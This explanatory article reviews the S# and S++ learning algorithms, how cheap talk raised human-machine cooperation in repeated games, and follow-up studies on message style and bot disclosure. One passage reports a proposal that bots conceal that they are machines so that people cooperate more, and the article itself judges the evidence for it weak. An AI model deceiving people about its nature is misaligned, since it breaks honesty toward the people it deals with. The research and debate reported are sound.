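# Cooperating with Machines: the S# algorithm, cheap talk and human-machine cooperation

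## Repeated games, cheap talk and the algorithm S++

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) reported that a learning algorithm, S# (pronounced "S sharp"), cooperated with people in repeated two-player games about as often as people cooperate with each other, if the players could exchange messages that did not directly affect their payoffs. They concluded that a fairly simple set of mechanisms is enough for people and machines to cooperate across many kinds of game.

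Driverless cars and trading programs, which "Cooperating with Machines" gives as examples, have to deal with people whose interests partly conflict and partly coincide with their owners'. The games that computers became famous for playing, such as chess, poker and Go, are zero-sum: whatever one player wins, the other loses, so they have no reason to cooperate. S# grew out of S++, an earlier algorithm by the computer scientist Jacob Crandall for games in which the players' interests partly coincide. S++ plays these games without communicating, and it still supplies most of the strategy in S#.

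### Repeated games and what counts as cooperation

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice, and collect points (the first player's come first in each cell):

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

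Defecting earns more whatever the partner does: 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In a repeated game, the same players meet for many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier moves, so a player who gains points by defecting now can lose points later. Crandall and colleagues also assume that neither player knows when the game will end, so neither is tempted to defect in a known last round.

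A repeated stochastic game is a repeated game in which each round may consist of a sequence of moves instead of a single choice. The team used one called the Block Game, in which two players take turns picking from nine numbered blocks until each holds three. A valid set earns the sum of its numbers and an invalid set loses points. According to *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, October 2017), a preprint of the study, the players can settle for 18 points each, or one can take the best set for 40 points and leave the other with 10.

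Because the meaning of cooperation isn't obvious in a game like that, the researchers adopted a general definition. A player's maximin value is the highest payoff that the player can guarantee whatever the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, since a player who always defects never gets less, while a cooperator may get 0. Mutual cooperation is defined as the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over their maximin values. In the prisoner's dilemma, this matches ordinary usage. When both players cooperate, the product is (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4, but if they take turns exploiting each other they average 2.5 points each, and the product is only 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. In the Block Game, though, mutual cooperation means taking turns at the 40-point set, which gives each player an average of 25 points, compared with 18 from an even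 split. A pair that amicably split the blocks 18–18 in every round would therefore score zero for cooperation. The standard is demanding, but players who meet it more often tend to earn more. In the last of the 2018 user studies, the correlation between a player's payoffs and the share of rounds with mutual cooperation was 0.909.

Cheap talk is communication that neither binds the sender nor directly affects the payoffs. In the 2018 design, each player could send messages from a fixed list before a round, and saw the partner's messages only after sending. A player could promise to cooperate and then defect, so in a one-off prisoner's dilemma the partner would have little reason to believe the promise. Over many rounds, the partner can check promises against the sender's moves. Non-binding proposals may also help the two players settle on one of several possible plans. Crandall and colleagues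 cite earlier research which found that cheap talk raises cooperation among people.

### Why methods from zero-sum games often fail

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy protects the player using it against any opponent, so a program can compute one in advance and largely ignore who its opponent is.

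Repeated games with mixed interests offer no such shortcut, because they have too many equilibria. Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, point out that an infinitely repeated game has infinitely many by the folk theorem. In the prisoner's dilemma, these include permanent mutual defection and steady cooperation under threat of punishment. With the right threats, they also include an arrangement in which one player defects every other round and the other keeps cooperating, since the second player still averages 1.5 points, more than the 1 point from mutual defection. The two players will not prefer the same equilibrium, and both are learning, so the best reply to a partner's past behaviour may already be out of date. Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, found that most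 leading learning algorithms did poorly in some important repeated games because they could not make profitable compromises.

The problem shows up in a popular family of algorithms, those that minimise regret. Regret is the gap between what a player earned and what its best available strategy would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. Minimising it is central to the champion poker programs. But regret is calculated as if the opponent's moves were fixed, and a real partner would have reacted. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) gives the example of 20 rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. With the payoffs above, always cooperating earns 3 points a round and always defecting earns 1.2. Yet the defector has no regret and the cooperator has high regret, because defecting against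 the same 20 cooperative moves would have earned 5 points each time. An algorithm that minimises regret here therefore moves towards always defecting, which earns less.

Crandall proposed measuring disappointment instead, which also compares a player with its best available strategy but accounts for how the partner would have responded. No algorithm can guarantee low disappointment against every partner. Suppose a partner cooperates for 100 rounds, then keeps cooperating only if the other player's first 100 moves matched a secret sequence. No player could know to play that sequence. Crandall therefore set the more modest goal of doing well quickly against the kinds of algorithm a player is likely to meet.

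### From aspirations to experts

S++ comes from a line of work in which players satisfice, meaning that they settle for something good enough instead of looking for the best strategy. In the model from *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998), each player has an aspiration level and changes its move only when its last payoff fell below that level, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. The aspiration level moves towards the payoffs the player has been getting. The paper shows that if aspirations move slowly enough, and random shocks to them are rare, both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate most of the time in the long run. If both aspirations are at 2, for example, mutual defection leaves both players dissatisfied and exploitation leaves the victim dissatisfied, so somebody keeps changing moves until both cooperate.

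Stimpson, Goodrich and Walters (2001) simulated a simple version of the rule in *Satisficing and Learning Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Chu and van Vliet (2011) report the results in *Multi-agent learning Satisficing strategies*, a set of lecture slides from Utrecht University. Of 5,000 repeated games with randomly drawn settings, 74% ended in mutual cooperation, 25% in a four-round cycle that never reached it, and 1% in mutual defection. With high starting aspirations, slow learning, similar opening moves and a large gap between the payoffs of cooperation and defection, all 5,000 runs converged to cooperation. When Chu and van Vliet repeated the last experiment, 94.1% of runs did.

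These players choose between single moves, which cannot express a threat or a deal to take turns. Crandall's 2014 paper applied the same satisficing rule, under the name S, to a choice among experts, which are ready-made strategies or simple learners that can each take over the play for a while. Other algorithms already chose among experts, but they lost points in the early rounds by trying out one poor expert after another. Their constant changes of behaviour also gave a partner little chance of working out what deal was on offer. To address this, Crandall's S++ adds a filter to S that makes most of the experts unavailable at any given time and uses the aspiration level to determine which.

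### How S++ works

Before the first round, S++ computes a range of possible compromises. It gives its own payoff a weight ω between 0 and 1, gives the partner's payoff the rest, and looks for the joint moves that maximise

ω × (own payoff) + (1 − ω) × (partner's payoff).

In the prisoner's dilemma, a weight of 0.9 leads to (5, 0), where S++ defects and the partner cooperates. A weight of 0.1 leads to (0, 5), and any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 leads to (3, 3). In games with several moves per round, the calculation treats the two players as a single decision-maker and finds the plan with the highest weighted total. Crandall (2015), in *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming*, used this kind of calculation to reduce such games to a handful of experts. S++ then adds compromises that alternate between two of these outcomes. Alternating between (3, 3) and (5, 0) averages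 (4, 1.5), between (3, 3) and (0, 5) averages (1.5, 4), and between (5, 0) and (0, 5) averages (2.5, 2.5). S++ leaves out longer cycles because a partner would have trouble recognising them.

The version that played against people keeps five compromises. One is the most nearly equal. Two others each give one of the players its highest payoff that still leaves the other at least its maximin value, and the last two spread the selection as widely as possible. Each compromise yields two experts, a trigger strategy and an expectant follower. Both play their part of the compromise as an offer, but only the trigger strategy punishes a partner who deviates. It holds the partner's payoff as low as it can until the deviation has left the partner worse off. When the offer is (3, 3), for example, a partner who defects once gains 2 points, and each round of punishment then lowers its payoff by at least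 2 compared with cooperating. The first round cancels the gain and the second turns it into a loss, so the punishment lasts two rounds.

Besides these ten experts, S++ has the maximin strategy, a "preventative" strategy, and a simple learner called MBRL-1, which models the partner's behavior and plays the best reply to it.

Once the game begins, S++ follows one expert for m rounds at a time, a stretch that in the 2014 version lasts until some combination of the two players' moves comes up for the second time. It then updates its aspiration level α, the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable:

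α(t + m) = λᵐ α(t) + (1 − λᵐ) R

Here R is the average payoff over those m rounds, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. The closer λ is to 1, the more slowly the aspiration moves.

Next, S++ filters out the experts whose potential is below α. An expert's potential is roughly the highest average payoff that one could expect from following it. For a trigger strategy, this is what S++ would earn if the partner accepted the offer.

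S++ chooses among them using a version of the old satisficing rule that is slightly slower to switch. If R was at least α, S++ keeps its current expert. If R fell short, S++ keeps the expert with probability (R/α)ᵐ and otherwise draws one at random from those that passed the filter. S++ therefore usually keeps its expert after a near miss, but almost certainly draws again after a large shortfall over several rounds.

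In a made-up example, let α be 3, λ be 0.9 and m be 1, and suppose that the experts include trigger strategies offering (3, 3), (4, 1.5) and (2.5, 2.5). (With only five places, S++ might in practice drop the last of these.) The fair offer of (3, 3) and the bullying offer of (4, 1.5) pass the filter, with potentials of 3 and 4. The even alternation is worth only 2.5, so S++ does not consider it. Now suppose both players defect. R is 1, and the aspiration falls to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. S++ keeps its expert with probability 1/2.8, or about 36%. A second round of mutual defection lowers the aspiration to 2.62 and a third to about 2.46, at which point the alternation also qualifies. With Crandall's 2014 setting of λ = 0.99, the aspiration falls much more slowly, and the alternation would qualify only after 29 rounds of mutual defection.

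S++ initially sets its aspiration to the highest potential of any expert, so it starts by demanding a high payoff and lowers its demand only when the partner refuses. Crandall and colleagues paired S++ with a copy of itself in Chicken, a game in which each player would like the other to give way and both do worst if neither does. The two copies first tried to bully each other, then moved to fair, cooperative experts. Starting with a high aspiration can also reduce the payoff S++ earns, because it rejects any compromise worth less than its current aspiration, even a safe one. Later experiments with people examined this tendency. In the 2014 version, S++ played only the maximin strategy once its total payoff fell a fixed amount below what the maximin value would have brought. That version was also less able to bully. In the prisoner's dilemma, it had no trigger strategy for (4, 1.5), because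 Crandall left out offers that a partner who remembers only the last round could not learn to accept.

All of this requires knowing the partner's payoffs, which one would usually have to guess outside the laboratory. Crandall tested how much wrong guesses matter by adding random errors to each player's estimate of the other's payoffs. The errors barely reduced the performance of S++, but considerably reduced that of algorithms that commit to a single strategy computed in advance.

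### Tests against algorithms and against people

For the 2018 paper, Crandall and colleagues compared S++ with 24 other algorithms from economics, evolutionary biology and machine learning. They used all 144 structures of games in which two players have two moves each and strictly rank the four outcomes. The games lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. They measured success in six ways. The first three measures were an algorithm's average payoff against all partners, the share of partners against which it earned more than any rival, and its worst relative result. The other three tested how it fared in changing populations, using a simulation of 10,000 generations in which successful algorithms spread and two kinds of elimination tournament.

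Six measures at three lengths give every algorithm 18 ranks. S++ came first in 15 of them and second in the other three.

| Algorithm | Mean rank out of 25 | Best and worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 1, 2 |
| Bully (always pushes for its own best deal) | 4.8 | 1, 20 |
| S++ with simpler experts | 6.1 | 2, 10 |
| S (no aspiration filter) | 6.4 | 3, 10 |
| Generalised tit-for-tat | 15.3 | 8, 23 |
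| Exp3 (regret-minimising choice among experts) | 17.2 | 6, 25 |
| Random moves | 24.4 | 23, 25 |

The low rank of generalised tit-for-tat is perhaps the most surprising result in the table, given how well ordinary tit-for-tat does in the prisoner's dilemma. It offers the Nash bargaining solution and punishes departures from it, so it is close to one of S++'s own experts. Used alone, it cannot adapt to a partner who wants something else, and its rank by average payoff fell from 11th in the shortest games to 22nd in the longest. The table also gives a rough idea of what makes S++ strong. Simplifying the experts lowers its rank by about five places, and so does removing the filter.

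Ranks do not show how large the differences were, and some may have been small. Crandall mentions an earlier comparison of 16 algorithms on randomly generated games in which the best and the worst differed by only 0.07 in average payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1. The partners were also all algorithms, chosen by the team that had developed the winner. Still, a lead that holds on every measure and at every length is hard to attribute to a lucky choice of test. S++ also reached cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma within relatively few rounds in self-play (against a copy of itself), while many learning algorithms need thousands, if they reach it at all. People will not play thousands of rounds, so without that speed there would have been little point in testing S++ with them.

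In the first user study, participants played four repeated games of at least 50 rounds each, with other people, with S++ and with MBRL-1 on its own. S++ cooperated with copies of itself, but S++ and a person reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either. Crandall and colleagues wrote in the 2017 preprint that S++ cooperated with people as often as people did with each other in the same studies, but that sentence does not appear in the main text of the published paper.

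If that is right, matching human cooperation is a low standard when players can't talk, because a silent algorithm had already met it with poor results. A better test is whether pairs that include a machine can reach a high level of cooperation, which copies of S++ playing each other showed is possible in these games. The copies had the advantage of working from the same short list of deals. A person facing S++ saw only its moves and had to guess whether a defection was a punishment, an attempt at bullying or a change of plan. The researchers suspected that this guessing was the obstacle. S# is S++ with the ability to send messages about its plans and respond to its partner's messages.

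## The 2018 study: adding messages and testing S# with people

Most learning algorithms could not describe their plans to a person, because what they learn has no obvious translation into words. S++ is an exception because it follows one expert at a time, and most of its experts are built around a deal that fits in a sentence, such as "we both cooperate" or "we take turns". To make S#, Crandall and colleagues added messages that describe the current expert's plan, and let the partner's proposals influence which expert S# chooses. When the players cannot send messages, S# plays exactly like S++.

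### How S# chooses its messages

S# gives each expert a finite-state machine, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. An event in the game, such as the partner breaking a deal, moves the expert to another state and triggers one or more speech acts, which are messages from a fixed list (Crandall and colleagues count 19 in their preprint). The events are general, such as the partner doing what the expert expected or profiting from doing something else, so the same machines work in any game.

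In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the trigger strategy that offers (3, 3) opens by proposing that both players cooperate and warns that it will punish a partner who doesn't. If the partner cooperates, it sends praise, such as "Sweet. We are getting rich!", a phrase quoted in *Let's make a deal*, a news article from Crandall's university, BYU. If the partner defects, it sends a complaint ("Curse you!") and checks whether the partner gained. The partner got 5 points instead of 3, so the strategy announces a punishment ("You will pay for that!") and starts to defect. During the punishment it sends gloating messages ("In your face!"). After two rounds, the partner has lost more than it gained by defecting, so the strategy sends a message of forgiveness and proposes cooperation again.

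The messages tell the partner that S# defected as punishment, what the punishment was for and how to avoid another, so the partner doesn't have to guess.

S# also has messages for negotiating. *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up study that reused S#, lists the events that trigger them. These events include choosing a new strategy, accepting the partner's proposal, and finding that both players could earn more. S# can reject a proposal because it seems unfair or because the partner has not been trustworthy.

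In simple games, S# proposes exact moves. In the Block Game, each player makes several moves per round, so proposing them all would be clumsy. S# instead sends vaguer messages such as "Let's cooperate" or "I get the higher payoff", and the partner has to work out which blocks to take.

The same expert picks both the message and the move, so S# usually does what it proposes, but it can abandon a plan if it switches to another expert.

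Being open about its plans also makes S# easier to exploit. It therefore goes quiet when a partner repeatedly ignores its proposals, which the researchers compare to the silent treatment people use as a punishment. In Oudah and colleagues' study, the chance that S# speaks starts at 100% and falls by ten percentage points each time the partner fails to follow a proposal, reaching 10% after nine.

### How S# responds to proposals

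S++ considers every expert whose potential is at least its aspiration level α. When the partner has proposed a plan, S# narrows the choice further, to

E(t) = {experts in E_cong(t) whose potential is at least α(t)}

where E_cong(t) is the set of experts whose plans fit the partner's latest proposal. If no expert meets both conditions, S# ignores the proposal and chooses as S++ would.

Suppose that S#'s aspiration α is 2.8 in the prisoner's dilemma and the partner proposes that both players always cooperate. The trigger strategy offering (3, 3) fits the proposal, and so does the expectant follower, which makes the same offer without the threat. Both have a potential of 3, so S# can choose either, but it no longer considers the bullying offer of (4, 1.5). If the partner instead proposes that the players take turns exploiting each other, the proposal has no effect, because each player would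 average only 2.5, which is below α.

S# starts with a high aspiration level that the partner's messages never change, so it may turn down a fair offer in the early rounds even if the partner keeps repeating it. Messages help the two players agree on a deal only once S# is willing to accept one.

Accepting proposals also lets a dishonest partner exploit S#. Once the aspiration has dropped to 3, a partner could keep proposing mutual cooperation and then defect each time. To limit the damage, S# takes a partner's proposals into account less often if the partner has failed to follow earlier ones.

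### The three games in the final study

Crandall and colleagues ran three user studies, with 220 participants and 472 games in total. These figures include the first study, in which people played S++ without messages, and a study of the Block Game that used an early version of S#. In the last study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the Alternator Game and the prisoner's dilemma with each other or with the complete S#. The interface hid which kind of partner they had. In some conditions, the players could exchange messages, and people had to choose theirs from the list of speech acts available to S#.

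Oudah and colleagues used games with the same three names, and the payoffs show what cooperation requires in each game. Their prisoner's dilemma is the one from the previous section with every payoff multiplied by 20.

In Chicken, each player can give way or hold firm:

| | Second player gives way | Second player holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **First player gives way** | 84, 84 | 33, 100 |
| **First player holds firm** | 100, 33 | 0, 0 |

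A player who always gives way gets at least 33 points, which is the maximin value. If both players always give way, the product of their gains over that value is (84 − 33)² = 2,601. If they take turns holding firm, they average 66.5 points each and the product is only about 1,122. Mutual cooperation, defined as the Nash bargaining solution, therefore means both players give way every time. The temptation to hold firm against a partner who gives way is modest, since it earns 16 extra points, but the partner loses 51.

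The Alternator Game has three moves for each player:

| | Second player: X | Second player: Y | Second player: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player: A** | 0, 0 | 35, 70 | 100, 40 |
| **First player: B** | 70, 35 | 10, 10 | 45, 30 |
| **First player: C** | 40, 100 | 30, 45 | 40, 40 |

Here the players do best by alternating between A with Z, which gives (100, 40), and C with X, which gives (40, 100). Each then averages 70 points, well above the maximin value of about 31. If both players are generous in the same round, they play C and Z and get 40 each, and if both try to take the 100 points, they get nothing. They have to agree on who gets the 100 points first and then keep alternating, which is much easier if one of them can propose it.

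### What happened when people and S# could talk

Without messages, neither two people nor a person and S# cooperated often. With messages, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation doubled for both kinds of pair. Crandall and colleagues plot the proportions for the final study but don't give them in the text. In the first study, S++ and a person cooperated mutually in less than 30% of rounds. If pairs without messages did about as well in the final study, doubling would have raised mutual cooperation to less than 60% of rounds.

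Two copies of S# playing each other did best. Even without messages, they cooperated about as often as pairs that included a person did with messages. When the two copies could also send messages, they cooperated far more consistently than those pairs.

The researchers also measured how long each pair took to reach two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation. Messages shortened this time for both people and S#. Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner*, had blamed slow learning, along with random exploration, for the rarity of algorithms that learn while they interact with people.

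S# sent significantly more of the listed messages that the researchers classed as hate or threats, while people sent more praise. Yet the participants rated S# and human partners similarly on a five-point scale for intelligence, clarity of intentions and usefulness of communication, and judged S# to be human about as often as they did real people. None of these differences was statistically significant.

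The final study compared S# with and without messages, so it shows the combined effect of speaking and listening, but not how much each contributed with human partners. Simulations of S# playing itself indicated that both helped.

### Honesty and loyalty

Crandall and colleagues point to loyalty and honesty to explain why two copies of S# did so much better than two people. After a few rounds of mutual cooperation, S# rarely deviated, but many people did, and this almost always lowered their own payoffs. Many participants also broke promises they had made in their messages, and Crandall told BYU that about half of them lied at some point.

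*Learn to Collaborate with Humans* (Chenlinangjia, 2015), an earlier master's thesis supervised by Crandall, found a similar pattern. The most successful players opened with fair proposals and kept to them, while unsuccessful players failed to carry out their own proposals. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show how much the promises themselves mattered.

The researchers then estimated how often two people would have cooperated if everyone had been as honest and loyal as S#. They changed only the broken promises and departures from established cooperation, and assumed the players would otherwise have behaved as they did. On that assumption, pairs of people could have done nearly as well, on average, as pairs of S#.

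The assumption matters because players react to each other. A person whose partner had never broken a promise might have trusted the partner sooner, which would raise cooperation further, or might have noticed that the partner was easy to exploit. The estimate is good evidence that broken promises and desertions account for much of the gap, but it cannot predict what a group of honest and loyal people would do.

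S# is honest by design, since its messages describe the plan it is about to follow. Its loyalty comes from its rule for choosing experts, which sticks with satisfactory payoffs. Once 3 points a round counts as satisfactory, the rule keeps S# cooperating as long as the other player does. A person in the same position may wonder whether they could get 5. Crandall told BYU that the algorithm is in effect "learning that moral characteristics are good", but the rule is enough to explain its loyalty.

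### The Block Game

The Block Game experiment used S#-, an early version of S# that sent messages but did not respond to its partner's. Like people, S#- earned substantially more with human partners when it could send messages. S++, which could not send messages, had generally failed to form effective relationships with people in games of this kind. S#- never specified which blocks each player should take, so its results suggest that vague proposals can be enough.

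But this is weaker evidence than the results from the simpler games. The main text reports average payoffs for the Block Game, not the share of rounds with mutual cooperation, and payoffs could rise because the players settled for the even split of 18 points each instead of taking turns at the 40-point set. The researchers say that S#- was held back by its inability to listen, so the complete S# might have done better. In the main text of their preprint, Crandall and colleagues credited the result to "S#" and mentioned S#-, the early version, only in a figure caption. The published paper names S#- in both places.

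### How closely S# matched people

The 2018 paper's abstract describes S# as cooperating "at levels that rival human cooperation". Replacing one of two human players with S# made little visible difference to how often the pair cooperated, with or without messages. The result with messages is more impressive because two people cooperated twice as often with messages as without them, when their cooperation was low, so S# had a higher standard to match.

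The human players, however, could send only messages from a list written for S#. This limited how far they could explain themselves, apologise, bargain over details or ask what the other player meant, as people normally do in conversation. S# was therefore compared with people using an algorithm's vocabulary, who might have cooperated better if they could write freely. The restriction also makes it less surprising that participants couldn't tell S# from a person, since both used the same stock phrases.

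The sample was also small. To analyze how quickly pairs began to cooperate, Crandall and colleagues had 36 pairings of each kind that involved a person, or 12 per game if they were evenly divided. Suppose the share of cooperative rounds had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across pairings, which is plausible if some pairs cooperate almost always and others hardly ever. The 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups of 36 would be about 16 points in either direction. S# could therefore be noticeably better or worse than a human partner without the researchers detecting it. The same caution applies to the ratings and the guesses about who was human. To show that S# and people are equivalent, the researchers would have needed to decide in advance how large a difference matters, and then collect enough data to rule it out.

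BYU's article about the study claimed more than the paper showed. It said that machines programmed with S# outperformed humans in most instances at finding compromises that benefit both sides. In the paper, two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did, but S# paired with a person did not. Crandall's comment in the article correctly compares two humans with two machines. Two copies of S# can also interpret each other's messages exactly, an advantage that few real partners would share.

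BYU also reports that cheap talk doubled cooperation regardless of the game or pairing, but the paper claims this only for pairs that include a person.

### Will the result hold in other games?

Crandall and colleagues acknowledge that they tested people in only five repeated games. All had two players and perfect information, meaning both players knew the payoffs and could see each other's moves. The next problems they name are games with more than two players, games with hidden information and games whose payoffs change from round to round.

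*Cooperating with Machines* gives two reasons for "some confidence" that the result will generalise. The five games were chosen to represent different classes of conflict, and S++ had performed consistently well with other algorithms across all classes of two-move games and in several more complex ones.

The first reason is the stronger one, though the study that tested the complete S# with people covered only three games. S++, the underlying strategy, had already coped with many kinds of game against other algorithms when it failed to cooperate consistently with people. S# added communication, and its performance against algorithms that send no messages cannot show whether people in a new game will understand its proposals or believe them.

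## Follow-up experiments, 2018 to 2020: wording, disclosure and risk

The 2018 experiments did not establish how much the messages S# sent contributed to cooperation, or whether people would cooperate as readily with a partner they knew to be a machine. Three later papers by overlapping teams examined these questions. They also help explain why S# so often fails to establish cooperation with people when it cannot talk.

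### Which messages work

In their 2018 study of message styles, Oudah and colleagues judged algorithms on influence and popularity. They measured influence by how often the partner cooperated and how much the algorithm earned, and popularity by how participants rated the algorithm's character and whether they wanted to play with it again.

They compared S# with EEE#, which chooses among the same experts but is more lenient. EEE# usually follows the expert with the highest average earnings so far, and otherwise picks one at random. The chance of a random pick falls from 30% at the start to about 5% by round 50. EEE# has no aspiration level to rule out poor deals, so a partner can lead it to accept deals that favour the partner, especially in the early rounds.

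Each algorithm used four message styles, one of which was silence. The polite style followed Dale Carnegie's 1937 self-help book *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, the neutral style imitated an emotionless robot, and the rude style belittled the partner.

| Event | Polite | Neutral | Rude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner defects | "understandable, but it won't help u" | "that was not what I expected" | "selfish traitor!" |
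| The algorithm has punished the partner | "I'm really sorry I had to do that" | "I punished u" | "take that" |
| The last round went well | "thank you" | (no message) | "I make great deals" |

The three speaking styles used the same words to propose moves. The silent versions sent nothing, but still took the partner's proposals into account.

The 96 participants each played four 50-round games at the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi. Half played with S# and half with EEE#, with a different message style in each game. They did not know whether their partner was a person. They could write their own messages but had to choose their proposals from a list.

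The algorithms had the least influence when they were silent. Even when their messages were rude, people cooperated more and the algorithms earned more than with no messages. A likely reason is that partners could still learn from the rude messages which moves the algorithm was proposing and when it was about to punish them. However, participants rated the character of rude partners lower than that of polite or neutral ones. The polite and neutral styles did about equally well on every measure, so avoiding insults seems to matter more than paying compliments.

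With human partners, it is not enough for S# to listen to proposals without speaking. People cooperated less with the silent S# than with the silent EEE#, and rated its character worse. When the algorithms could speak, S# had more influence than EEE#. It answered exploitation by defecting in the next round 76% of the time, compared with 27% for EEE#. People therefore had to cooperate with S# to earn well, but could often get away with exploiting EEE#. Quick punishment seems to work much better when the partner knows what it is for.

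In a second study, 48 people at Brigham Young University played the same games with the polite S# and three restricted versions, one polite, one rude and one silent. The restricted versions could not propose plans, warn of punishment or understand the partner's proposals. The polite one still opened by asking what the partner thought they should do, but couldn't process the answer.

The full S# earned more than all three restricted versions, got more cooperation and received better character ratings. Participants also said they understood its intentions better. The restricted polite version thanked people and urged them to cooperate, but it did no better than the restricted silent one on any of the main measures. Most of the benefit of talking in these games therefore seems to come from exchanging specific plans. The restricted versions could neither state plans nor understand them, so the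 second study cannot separate the effects of these two abilities.

Neither study included pairs of people, so they help explain why S#'s messages work but do not test again whether S# matches human cooperation.

### When people know that the partner is a bot

Participants in the 2018 experiments might have cooperated less if they had known they were playing an algorithm. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, tested the effect of this knowledge in the prisoner's dilemma. They recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had each play at least 50 rounds. They varied both the partner and what they told the participant about the partner:

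| | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner was human** | 170 people | 180 people |
| **Partner was a bot** | 160 people | 188 people |

The design separates the effect of the bot's play from the effect of the label, because some people played a bot they believed was human and others played a human they believed was a bot.

Overall, participants cooperated in 46% of their decisions with bots and 41% with humans. These figures count one player's moves, so they are not comparable with the 2018 paper's rates of mutual cooperation. They also combine participants who received true information with those who received false information. The rate was higher with bots because they kept cooperation steady, while cooperation between people declined as the game went on.

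Telling people that their partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even when partners had made the same moves. It also reduced cooperation with humans labelled as bots. Over the whole game, the drop in cooperation cancelled the bots' advantage. For most of the game, people cooperated less with partners they knew were bots than with partners they knew were human. The two rates matched only towards the end, when cooperation between people had fallen.

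Experience with the bots did not noticeably reduce the penalty. "No matter what the algorithm did, people just stuck to their prejudice," Talal Rahwan, one of the study's senior authors, said in Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots*. The researchers told another 190 participants that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot like a human. These participants behaved much like those who knew they were playing a bot but had not received the advice.

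The bots' learning may have made the problem worse. Their aspiration level started at 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation, and fell further when people knew they were playing a bot. As this level falls, the algorithm becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation, so a distrustful partner can end up with a less cooperative bot. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because people labelled as bots also did worse.

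The bots in this study used S++ and sent no messages, so the result does not show that disclosure cancels the effect of talk, the main finding of the 2018 paper. Messages might win over people who distrust a silent bot, but people might also take a machine's promises less seriously. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite earlier research in which people broke promises to a computer more easily than promises to a person. Testing this would require running the same four conditions with S# and messages.

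Later evidence is consistent with the penalty. Bazazi (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, notes that people are often less willing to cooperate with AI agents than with humans. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes an experiment on the same question with more than 3,000 people.

If disclosure reduces cooperation, one response would be to let bots hide what they are. A bot cannot ask its partner for permission to do this without revealing itself, so Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that people would have to agree in advance on when such deception is acceptable. In *Human bias burdens bots* (el-Showk, 2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt favours a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Rahwan says in the same article that it is still unclear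 which applications involve a trade-off between disclosure and cooperation at all. A ten-point loss in a prisoner's dilemma without communication is weak evidence for a general policy of deception, especially since nobody had yet tested whether a bot that disclosed what it was could make up the loss by talking.

### Safe and risky ways to cooperate

In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) asked why S# often fails to cooperate with people when it cannot talk. They used the Block Game, which they call the Block Dilemma. A set of three blocks is valid if the blocks all share a colour or a shape, or if they have nothing in common. A player with an invalid set loses a quarter of the set's total value.

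In Oudah and colleagues' 2015 version, the 40-point set is all the squares, which leaves the partner with the triangles, worth 10 points. The even split of 18 points each is the safe choice, since each player takes blocks with nothing in common. Taking turns at the squares gives each player more points on average, but one player has to accept 10 points instead of 18 first and trust the partner to take the triangles next.

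The researchers first had 20 pairs of people play 15 rounds for real money. Half the pairs could talk freely. The rest could not communicate, and sat behind blinders that let them see the blocks but not each other's faces. Pairs in both groups cooperated in some form in most rounds, but none of the ten silent pairs took turns at the squares. They mostly settled on the safe split and earned an average of $0.67 per person per round, while the talking pairs often took turns and averaged $1.08.

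By the 2018 paper's definition of mutual cooperation, the silent pairs would have scored zero, although most of them got along well.

Conversation helped people find the better plan, agree on it and defend it. In one pair, the first player kept taking the squares even after they had discussed sharing them. The second player wondered aloud, in a friendly way, whether retaliation would work, then tried it in the next round, which left both without a valid set. The first player then gave up the squares, and they took turns for the rest of the game. The second player acted much like one of S#'s trigger strategies.

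The team then simulated 40 pairings of S# bots in each condition. The bots often learned to take turns at the squares even without messages, and almost never settled on the safe split. Bullying, in which one bot repeatedly took the squares, was also more common than among people.

The difference arises because the aspiration rule makes S# start with high demands. With the 2015 point values, S# rules out strategies built on the safe split while its aspiration is above 18. It either demands the squares every round or tries to take turns. (The version in these studies could still end up with the safe split in the first two rounds, because it began by playing a best response.) When two copies of S# play each other, demanding the squares every round soon fails for both, and taking turns is the next deal that meets both aspirations. A cautious person chooses the safe split, which S# rules out until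 its aspiration falls.

S# would eventually lower its demands, but it might not do so before the game ends. Suppose its aspiration is 25 and it earns nothing in each round. With λ = 0.9, the aspiration falls below 18 after four rounds, but with Crandall's 2014 setting of λ = 0.99, it takes 33 rounds, more than twice as many as these games last.

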